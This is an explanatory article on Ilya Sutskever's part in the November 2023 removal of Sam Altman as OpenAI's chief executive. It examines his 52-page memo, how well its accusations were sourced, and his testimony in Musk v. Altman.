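# Ilya Sutskever's part in the firing of Sam Altman, and his later testimony about it

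## What did Sutskever do in November 2023?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In November 2023 he also sat on its board. On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sutskever and three other directors had voted for the removal. By Monday Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part and, while still a director, had signed a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman. Altman had his job back by the middle of the week.

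Much of what is now known about Sutskever's role comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Sutskever testified twice, at a deposition (transcribed questioning before trial) on 1 October 2025 and before a jury on 11 May 2026. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo, the Altman memo, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

### The board and its powers

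OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation, an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Building it turned out to require very large computers, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft put in $13 billion over three deals, the last and largest in 2023, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

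Investors' money did not give them a say over who ran OpenAI. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and in its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". In a 2018 term sheet, also among the exhibits that The Verge listed, OpenAI had warned investors that the directors' fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners" (the investors).

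Six people sat on the board in the autumn of 2023, as Fortune (2023) listed them:

- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist of OpenAI
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

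D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who did not work at OpenAI, are known as the independent directors. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the board, four of its six members, to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The independent directors had three votes, and Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to supply the fourth, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

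Firing Altman would have been even harder a year earlier, when the board had nine members and a majority took five votes. Three of those members (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) left during 2023. Since October 2025, firing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter item on an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer.

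### The vote and the announcement

The independent directors already had some concerns about Altman when Sutskever approached them. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner, in video testimony for the trial, said Sutskever had reached out to confide some of his own concerns, and described this as a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. Sutskever and the three independent directors then held talks, and at their request he wrote the Altman memo and sent it only to them.

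On Thursday 16 November the four of them signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes the document from the trial evidence. The vote was 4–0, but neither Altman nor Brockman took part.

Altman found out the next day, around noon Pacific time, a few minutes before everyone else. He was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch the Formula 1 race there, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Within half an hour, Sutskever had invited Brockman to a second call and told him that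 Altman had been fired.

In a short public announcement, the board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered it in doing its job. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair and his board seat. The board said he would keep his role at the company, but that evening he posted a message, reproduced by Gizmodo, saying "based on today's news, I quit." Three senior researchers also resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

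Sutskever defended the decision to the staff at a company-wide meeting the same day and denied that it was a hostile takeover. The staff got little further explanation. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to them that the cause was a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" (Fortune, 2023, quoting Axios), and he ruled out malfeasance.

### The weekend and the employee letter

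Investors and executives began to press for Altman's return almost at once. Over the same weekend, the directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday he joined a call between the board and Anthropic's leaders about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it. The talks ended very quickly because, as he recalled, Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

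On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them both, in different roles, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2023) cited. The board instead replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. In a statement that night, the directors stood by the firing as "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked at about 2:30 a.m. which way things were going, she answered, "Directionally very bad."

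On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Employees who threatened to quit could now move to Microsoft and work under Altman again.

The employee letter came out that day. Its signatories told the board that the way it had removed Altman and Brockman "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. On 20 November Fortune reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed. By the next day the count was 745 out of about 770, and Field puts the eventual total at more than 750. In a review of the episode for corporate boards, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) gave the share as "over 90%", which is consistent with all of these figures.

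Sutskever signed the letter, on which Murati's name came first. The executives who wanted Altman back took Sutskever's signature as a sign that the board was about to give in. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. Scott asked whether it was for real this time. "It seems so," she replied, citing Sutskever's signature.

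Sutskever's vote had been necessary to fire Altman, but his change of mind was not enough to bring Altman back. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, outnumbered Sutskever three to one. They had to give way as well before Altman could return.

### Altman's return and Sutskever's departure

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Sutskever voted to reinstate him, according to Piedmont Exedra's report on his trial testimony. Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and was to be joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not yet their board seats. Altman also agreed to an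 inquiry into the events, which became known as the WilmerHale review after the law firm that carried it out.

Sutskever's own position took longer to settle. When Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November, he wrote that Sutskever would no longer be a director but that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, lost his board seat, while D'Angelo, who had also voted for the firing and had not publicly recanted, kept his.

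Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Shortly afterwards the company disbanded its Superalignment Team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He told the jury that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". Later in 2024 he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Asked at his deposition why he had left OpenAI, he said that he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company, and he did not mention Altman or the firing.

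### The lawsuit, and what it added

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and took the case to federal court that August. The defendants at trial were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk mainly complained that they had abandoned the charitable mission he had paid for and enriched themselves and Microsoft instead. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI said he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

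Musk's lawsuit was about donations and corporate form, but his lawyers had two uses for the 2023 board vote. The first concerned what happened to the board. In his early 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon republished, Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had forced out a majority of the directors and replaced them with "underqualified and compliant allies". If that was right, the nonprofit lost control of the company in the same week it tried to exercise it. The second concerned Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) covers an April 2026 filing in which Musk spelled out his request that the court remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had also remarked that the case depended partly on "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". The board had fired Altman for a lack of candour,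 so Musk's side had an obvious reason to raise the firing.

Three lawyers did most of the talking in the known parts of Sutskever's deposition. Steven Molo represented Musk and had an interest in showing how serious the accusations against Altman were. Sarah Eddy, who represented OpenAI, challenged how Sutskever had obtained them. Simona Agnolucci, Sutskever's own lawyer, objected often and told him not to give a figure for his stake in OpenAI. Sutskever, who was Musk's most useful witness against Altman, did say that he still had a stake, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

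Sutskever's part in the removal was public in 2023, but the preparation for it was not. OpenAI's announcement named the four remaining directors, and the press soon identified Sutskever as a driving force behind Altman's removal and the one who had told him about it. Sutskever's signature on the employee letter and his regret were also public from the start. The Altman memo and a similar one about Brockman did not become public that year. Some details of the preparation reached the press before Sutskever testified, notably in a *Wall Street Journal* article of March 2025. Both Molo and Eddy asked him about the article, and he corrected it on at least one point. The document of 16 November and Murati's text messages came out as trial evidence in 2026.

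## What did the memo say, and how well was it sourced?

The public knows the Altman memo mainly through Sutskever's deposition, in which lawyers read passages aloud and asked him where he had got the information. Only part of the deposition is public. The posted transcript contains pages 128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312 and some pages from 349 onward, about thirty of more than 350 in total. A little more came out in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath (2026) quotes one of Sutskever's answers from that release that is not in the posted pages.

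Because of the gaps, the examples below are a lopsided sample. They come from pages 304 to 309 of the transcript, where Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, had good reason to pick examples with weak sourcing. Molo, Musk's lawyer, went through parts of the memo with Sutskever earlier in the day, but most of that exchange is missing. Together, the two lawyers touched on about a dozen of the memo's 52 pages, and the evidence in the other forty could be better or worse.

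The memo was Exhibit 19 at the deposition. Agnolucci kept the marked copy, and by her account the other lawyers had agreed to return theirs within three days. The trial could have made the memo public, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. The memo is not among the exhibits that The Verge listed for 29 April to 1 May, but Sutskever did not testify until 11 May, so its absence proves little. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), a report on his testimony that day, took the memo's length from the deposition, which weakly suggests that reporters still had no copy.

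### How the memo came about

Sutskever said the memo began with a request for screenshots. He had already told the independent directors what he thought of Altman when they asked him for evidence. On page 128 he said the request came "most likely" from D'Angelo, and on the next page he said it came from either D'Angelo or all three directors together. He could not remember when the request was made or D'Angelo's exact words.

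The headline and opening line of the Reuters report instead suggest that Sutskever spent a year collecting proof. Further down, he confirms that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and that he prepared the document at the board's request. That fits the deposition, and the headline probably confuses the time he spent considering Altman's removal with the time he spent preparing the document.

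Sutskever stated his conclusion on the first page of the memo, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and of "pitting his execs against one another", which Altman disputes. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination" (transcript, p. 130). The directors were therefore reading a one-sided argument against Altman, which they had requested knowing Sutskever's opinion of him.

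Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. When Molo pressed him on what harm a leak would do, he called it "a generalized concern". He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He left Brockman out too, because only the independent directors were taking part in the discussions. He thought he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati, though he didn't definitely remember doing so, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI.

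Because the memo was kept secret, Altman could not answer its accusations before the vote, and the colleagues whose words and experiences Sutskever was reporting could not correct him. Sutskever would presumably reply that Altman would have stopped the process if he had known about the memo.

Much less is known about the Brockman memo, which Sutskever also sent to the board. He said at the deposition that his lawyers had a copy, and the session ended with the lawyers arguing over why Molo did not. Molo said he had learned only that day that they had it. Agnolucci replied that Molo's team had known about the memo for some time and had never asked for it. Molo took the dispute to court, and on 31 October 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld a magistrate judge's order that Sutskever hand over the memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for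 Musk* (2025). She noted that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman, which means the directors had written accusations against both men when they voted.

### The safety board example

Sutskever told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" about what went into the Altman memo, and that he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Toner described the board's reasoning similarly in video testimony that Fortune reported, saying there was "no one single cause" and describing "a pattern of behavior". Many small pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they come from different sources, but Sutskever testified that "most or all" of his screenshots came from Murati.

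The best-documented example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed the company's models before release. Sutskever titled the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." In it, he accused Altman of telling Mira Murati that the legal department saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go through the DSB, when Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, held a different view.

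On page 306, Eddy questioned Sutskever about the section's sourcing. Sutskever agreed that every screenshot in it came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. When Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever said he got the information from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, but his information was secondhand.

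The admission was awkward for Sutskever, whose memo led to Altman's firing. But the charge was that Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion to a colleague, and whether Altman himself favoured the review does not settle whether he misreported Kwon. Sutskever did not withdraw the charge, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

Murati has since given her own evidence, in a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal department had decided that a new model could skip the DSB. "No," she said. She had checked with Kwon and found a "misalignment" because his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through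 the review. Peters does not name the model, but the people and the dispute match Sutskever's section. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, Murati has answered one of the questions that Sutskever could not, which was whether the review took place.

Murati's testimony makes the evidence much stronger, because she knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her. But she could not know firsthand what Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had been vague with him, or had changed his mind between the two conversations, Altman's statement would have been wrong but not a lie. Kwon could have cleared this up in the autumn of 2023, but Sutskever did not ask him.

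McCauley confirmed in her deposition, which Heath excerpts, that this example was one of six incidents behind the firing. "We saw screenshots to that effect," she said. Her testimony is good evidence that the memo influenced the directors, but it does little to corroborate the accusation, because the screenshots were presumably the ones Murati had supplied. The example is the only one of the six incidents that matches an episode in the known parts of the memo. Most of the others concerned Altman's dealings with the board, such as his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, so the directors needed Sutskever less for those.

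### Altman's exit from Y Combinator

On the memo's second page, Sutskever told the directors that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors" after "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". YC is Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman ran when he co-founded OpenAI.

The story reached Sutskever through at least two people, as Murati told him about a conversation she had had with Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not try to verify it with Lightcap. That is very thin sourcing for an accusation this serious. A record of the same behaviour at a previous employer would have helped the case against Altman more than another quarrel inside OpenAI, and people outside the company could have confirmed or denied it.

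The wording may also have come partly from Murati. Field, drawing on the trial evidence, describes a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati wrote in September 2022. She objected that constant panic "generates chaos and churn" and that people kept having to change priorities. The YC passage contains much the same complaint about a different organisation. Altman may have managed both places the same way, or Murati may have described what she had heard from Lightcap in terms she already used for her own experience. Sutskever had no way to tell, since he had heard only her version.

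At the bottom of the same page, Sutskever added that Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe as well", referring to the payments company where Brockman worked before OpenAI. This claim also came from Murati. Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it. When Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and added, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

### Rivalries among the executives

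A section titled "Pitting People Against Each Other" included two disputes involving the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei. These were old disputes by the autumn of 2023, as both siblings had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever labelled the first "Daniela versus Mira". Murati, one of the two women in that dispute, was his source for the claim that Altman had set them against each other.

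The second, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", involved Sutskever himself. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman took no firm position. Eddy asked why he was blaming Altman for something Amodei had wanted. Sutskever answered that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions (page 308). He did not know exactly what they were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman "should've rejected them outright". As he told it, the complaint was about indecision, which could support the charge that Altman let his executives fight but has no obvious bearing on whether Altman lied.

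Sutskever had more direct knowledge of the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research. He wrote in the memo that it "involves Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya." When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever replied that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", so he had heard one of the two versions from Altman himself.

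It is harder to say whether this was a lie. A manager who tells two rivals different things may be deceiving one of them, or may be putting off a decision and telling each what he wants to hear. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had seen it as lying. Agnolucci objected that the questioning was close to harassment and threatened to stop it, and Sutskever never answered.

### The alleged retaliation against Murati

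A later section of the memo was called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback." Sutskever included screenshots, again from Murati, of a review she had written of Altman. The transcript does not show what form the alleged retaliation took. The retaliation may have followed the September 2022 complaints, which Murati apparently shared with Altman directly.

This accusation had a possible witness besides Murati and Altman. Sutskever recorded that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had been present at meetings between the two, but he did not speak to her.

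A few pages later, the memo included text messages between Brockman and Altman. Sutskever first said he did not remember how he got them. When Eddy suggested Murati, Sutskever said he thought they had come from her. Nobody asked, at least in the public pages, how Murati had got the messages.

Unlike a secondhand story, a genuine screenshot preserves what someone wrote, no matter who passes it on. But the person passing it on chooses which messages to include, so the directors would have needed the surrounding conversations to judge the screenshots fairly. Judging by the transcript, the YC and Stripe allegations didn't have even screenshots to support them. They rested on what Murati had told Sutskever.

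### What Sutskever said about checking

Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to any of the people named in the memo. Sutskever said, as he had about Brockman, that it had not occurred to him. He also did not recall any discussion with the other directors about approaching those people.

Sutskever did suggest in the memo that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. The independent directors therefore bear some of the responsibility, because they had requested the memo and could see in it whom to ask.

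Sutskever said he had learned from this "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" (pages 306 and 307). When Eddy asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever would not quite say so. He said secondhand knowledge can be very useful, but it is "an invitation for further investigation".

By that standard, the memo was a reasonable basis for opening an inquiry but not for drawing conclusions. Sutskever still did not disown it. Reuters reported that at the trial seven months later, he confirmed that Altman's conduct had included undermining executives and setting them against one another.

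### Murati's part and her own testimony

Murati forwarded screenshots, and Sutskever told the jury that he had also discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters. She was an injured party in four of the six examples: the safety board, Daniela Amodei, Pachocki and the alleged retaliation. When the board removed Altman, it made her interim CEO. Her accusations may still be true, but a careful investigator would have wanted a second source for them.

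There is also good reason to take her seriously. Her 2022 complaints predate the firing by more than a year, so she did not invent her dissatisfaction for the occasion. In that document she asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly, writing "I don't want to find out from others". She also objected that he would tell her a person or area was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed that he go to her for information and set up in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

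The independent directors had also heard from Murati directly. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's conversations with them were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", and that her concerns and Sutskever's had materially advanced the board's own. The directors could therefore question the person who had supplied most of Sutskever's material rather than rely wholly on his retelling, though they would still hear only her side of each dispute.

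Under oath, Murati stood by her criticisms but described them more narrowly than Sutskever had, as "completely management related". She said that she had an incredibly hard job in a complex organisation and had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". Peters reports that she agreed with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and pitting executives against each other, which supports two of the three charges on the memo's first page. Her firmest reported support for the third charge, lying, is her answer about the DSB.

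Murati's support for Altman's return was not a retraction of her criticisms of him. She testified that after the firing OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She could believe that Altman managed badly and had said something untrue about a safety review, and still think that firing him overnight would destroy the company.

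Toner was less forgiving. She told the court that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" about her part in the decision. Because of Murati's silence, OpenAI's staff spent the weekend after the firing deciding whom to believe without knowing that much of the evidence against Altman had come from her. Her name would be first on the letter demanding his return.

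## Why did he vote for removal, and why did he reverse himself?

By November 2023 Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The *Wall Street Journal* article of March 2025 described him as waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement, and Sutskever confirmed this at his deposition. When Eddy asked which dynamics, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam" (page 311).

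No one has shown that Sutskever did anything to bring that majority about. Three directors left during 2023, for different reasons that he could no longer recall, and afterwards Altman and Brockman held two of the six remaining seats. When Eddy asked how long he had been planning to propose the removal, Sutskever objected to the word "planning". "It was not feasible prior; so I was not planning," he said. His public testimony describes no step he took against Altman while the board was still at full size.

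News reports of the trial disagree about that year. Reuters, as noted above, reported that he gathered evidence throughout it. CNN wrote that he had spent "months" on it, in an item carried by the San Francisco television station KGO in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. This fits the deposition best, because he collected screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them. CNN's "months" could still be right, since he did not remember the date of the request. Some of the complaints were also older than the memo (Murati had written hers in September 2022), so the evidence could go back more than a year even if his work on it did not.

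Even in October 2023, Sutskever did not seem to be building a coalition. That month Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and "at least at one point" Sutskever supported the idea. Within weeks he and Toner voted together to fire Altman. He may have been sincere both times, since disapproving of Toner's article gave him no reason to trust Altman. Or he may have been humouring Altman, from whom he was withholding his own views. The public parts of the deposition don't show which is true.

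### Management, trust and safe AGI

Sutskever's stated reasons were about how Altman ran the company. According to Reuters, he told the jury that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals. In the memo, he had similarly accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. He also blamed the lying for a loss of trust and productivity, Fortune reported.

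The argument is that executives who can't rely on what their chief executive tells them will work badly together, and that a company run that way will struggle with anything difficult. Building AGI safely is about as difficult as anything a company could attempt. The argument doesn't depend on a dangerous model or an alarming discovery in the lab.

In the week after the firing, Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman (Fortune, 2023). Other early press reports linked the firing to arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Toner soon rejected that explanation, saying the issue was trust rather than safety and the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI (Robison, 2023).

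Sutskever's testimony is close to Toner's account, though he gave more weight to safety, which he thought bad management would eventually damage. The known parts of the memo are consistent with this. Even in the section on the DSB, he accused Altman of misreporting a lawyer's opinion and did not claim that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. The forty or so pages that nobody has discussed in public could contain a specific safety warning, but he had a good opportunity to mention one at trial, and no report of his testimony includes one.

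He also had a personal grievance. In the memo's account of the Pachocki episode, he listed himself among the people Altman had undermined. He was therefore judging a dispute to which he was a party, though his involvement also gave him some direct knowledge of what had happened and doesn't make the accusation false.

### The reaction he did not expect

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the employees' anger astounded Sutskever because he had expected them to cheer. At the deposition, however, he said he "had not expected them to cheer" or "to feel strongly either way" (page 312). When Eddy asked why, he replied, "That's what I thought."

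Sutskever badly misjudged how people he had worked with for years would react to the firing. More than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The secrecy of the preparations probably contributed to his misjudgment, since it gave him little chance to gauge their reaction beforehand. It also left employees with almost no explanation for the firing, which made it easier for them to side with Altman.

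Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees, Reuters reported. But he heard in person from OpenAI's executives, who told the board at a meeting after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission.

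Toner disagreed. Sutskever remembered her saying something to the effect that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that" (page 304). The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, so if the company had become a threat to that mission, they could in principle serve it by letting the company fail.

Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with Toner, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me." He thought Altman should not run OpenAI, but he also thought the company was worth saving. Over the weekend the executives were telling him that he could not keep Altman out and also save the company.

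### The Anthropic proposal

The brief merger talks with Anthropic gave Sutskever another reason to worry about where the board was heading. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Drew noted in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected outright the conditions Amodei set when he wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, so Sutskever was unlikely to welcome Amodei as chief executive.

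Sutskever said at his deposition that he was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging OpenAI with another company. Asked why he opposed the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." At trial he used milder words, telling the jury he was "not excited" about it.

It is unclear whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her, and Sutskever testified that he did not know. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, an article based on a podcast about the transcript, says he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but his testimony does not go that far. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the merger than he was and that Toner was the most supportive, although he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it.

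After the transcript was released, Toner disputed this on X, writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' support. He had left open which side made the first move, but in both of his versions Toner was Anthropic's contact on the board, so her denial contradicted his testimony as well as the press coverage. Both were recalling a chaotic weekend from two years earlier.

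Eddy asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association. The personal links her questions suggested could explain how an approach came about, but they are not evidence that Toner made one. OpenAI's lawyers also had an obvious interest in suggesting that the people who fired Altman favoured a competitor.

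Sutskever has not said in any public testimony that the merger talks changed his mind about Altman. But the talks must at least have made it harder for him to assume that the four directors who agreed on firing Altman also agreed on what should happen to OpenAI afterward.

### The public regret

Sutskever announced his change of mind on X on Monday 20 November. He wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" and "I never intended to harm OpenAI." He added, "I love everything we've built together," and promised to "do everything I can to reunite the company." Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported the post and his signature on the employee letter that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

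The wording is narrower than many people took it to be. He wrote that he regretted taking part in the board's actions, and two of the other three statements were about damage to the company and how to repair it. He didn't write that Altman had been honest with the board, or that the directors had been wrong about him. Hardly anyone could have noticed the omission at the time, because the public didn't know that Sutskever had written 52 pages of accusations.

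Sutskever's sworn explanation for his reversal comes from the trial. The posted deposition transcript breaks off after Molo asks why the board reinstated Altman and clarifies that he means the board's reasons, not Sutskever's own. In court, Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune. Piedmont Exedra reported that he was worried about the instability the firing had caused. "It was a Hail Mary," he said.

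A Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game, or any last attempt that will probably fail. News reports differ slightly on what Sutskever was describing, but he much more likely meant his reversal than the firing. Piedmont Exedra presents the phrase as part of his answer to a question about why he had reversed himself, and Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* also applies it to his call for Altman's reinstatement. Wang mentions it right after Sutskever's year of concerns about Altman's leadership, so a reader could think he meant the firing.

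On that reading, he backed Altman's return because he saw it as the last chance to hold the company together. He did not need to trust Altman any more than before to do this. His post from 2023 has the same emphasis on harm to OpenAI and on reuniting it, so the explanation does not rest only on what he said two and a half years later, when it conveniently let him defend both of his votes. Murati, who also criticised Altman and worked for his return, has described the same fear that the company would fall apart, so at least one other person in a similar position reasoned as he says he did.

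His reaction to the outcome is a little harder to explain. When OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, Sutskever posted that "there exists no sentence in any language" that could convey how happy he was. That is remarkably warm for someone who had just tried to remove Altman for lying. He may have been overjoyed that the company had survived, whoever ran it. He also had reason to make peace in public, because his own future at OpenAI was undecided.

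### Did he withdraw the accusations?

Sutskever has made no public statement withdrawing his accusations against Altman. At the deposition, Molo read out the memo's opening accusation and asked whether it was "clearly your view at the time", and Sutskever said it was. That answer covers only his view in 2023. He went further at trial, telling the jury that Altman's conduct had included undermining executives and setting them against each other, even though he had conceded at the deposition that much of his information was secondhand.

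Sutskever seems to have regretted the firing while still believing much of what had led him to it. A director can think that a chief executive deserves to be removed and still regret a dismissal that nearly destroys the company.

He may also have become more pessimistic about finding someone better. In 2025 he told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and compared it to choosing between politicians (page 300). He thought it would be very hard for someone "who would be described as a saint" to reach that position, though "worth trying". He described this as his view "right now", which suggests that he once thought differently, but the posted transcript doesn't include the question he was answering.

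### His criticism of the process

Eddy asked Sutskever whether the process before the removal had been correct. Sutskever answered, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters" (page 301).

He had shown some unease on the day of the firing. At the company meeting, someone asked him whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world. He agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it", but insisted that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

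The directors were also not close. Sutskever said he had interacted "not too frequently" with Toner in 2023 before they talked about Altman's management, and not frequently with McCauley either. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person. Asked how familiar the two were with the company's operations, he said they seemed to have "some familiarity" but that it was hard for him to assess. Toner and McCauley therefore depended heavily on what insiders such as Sutskever and Murati told them.

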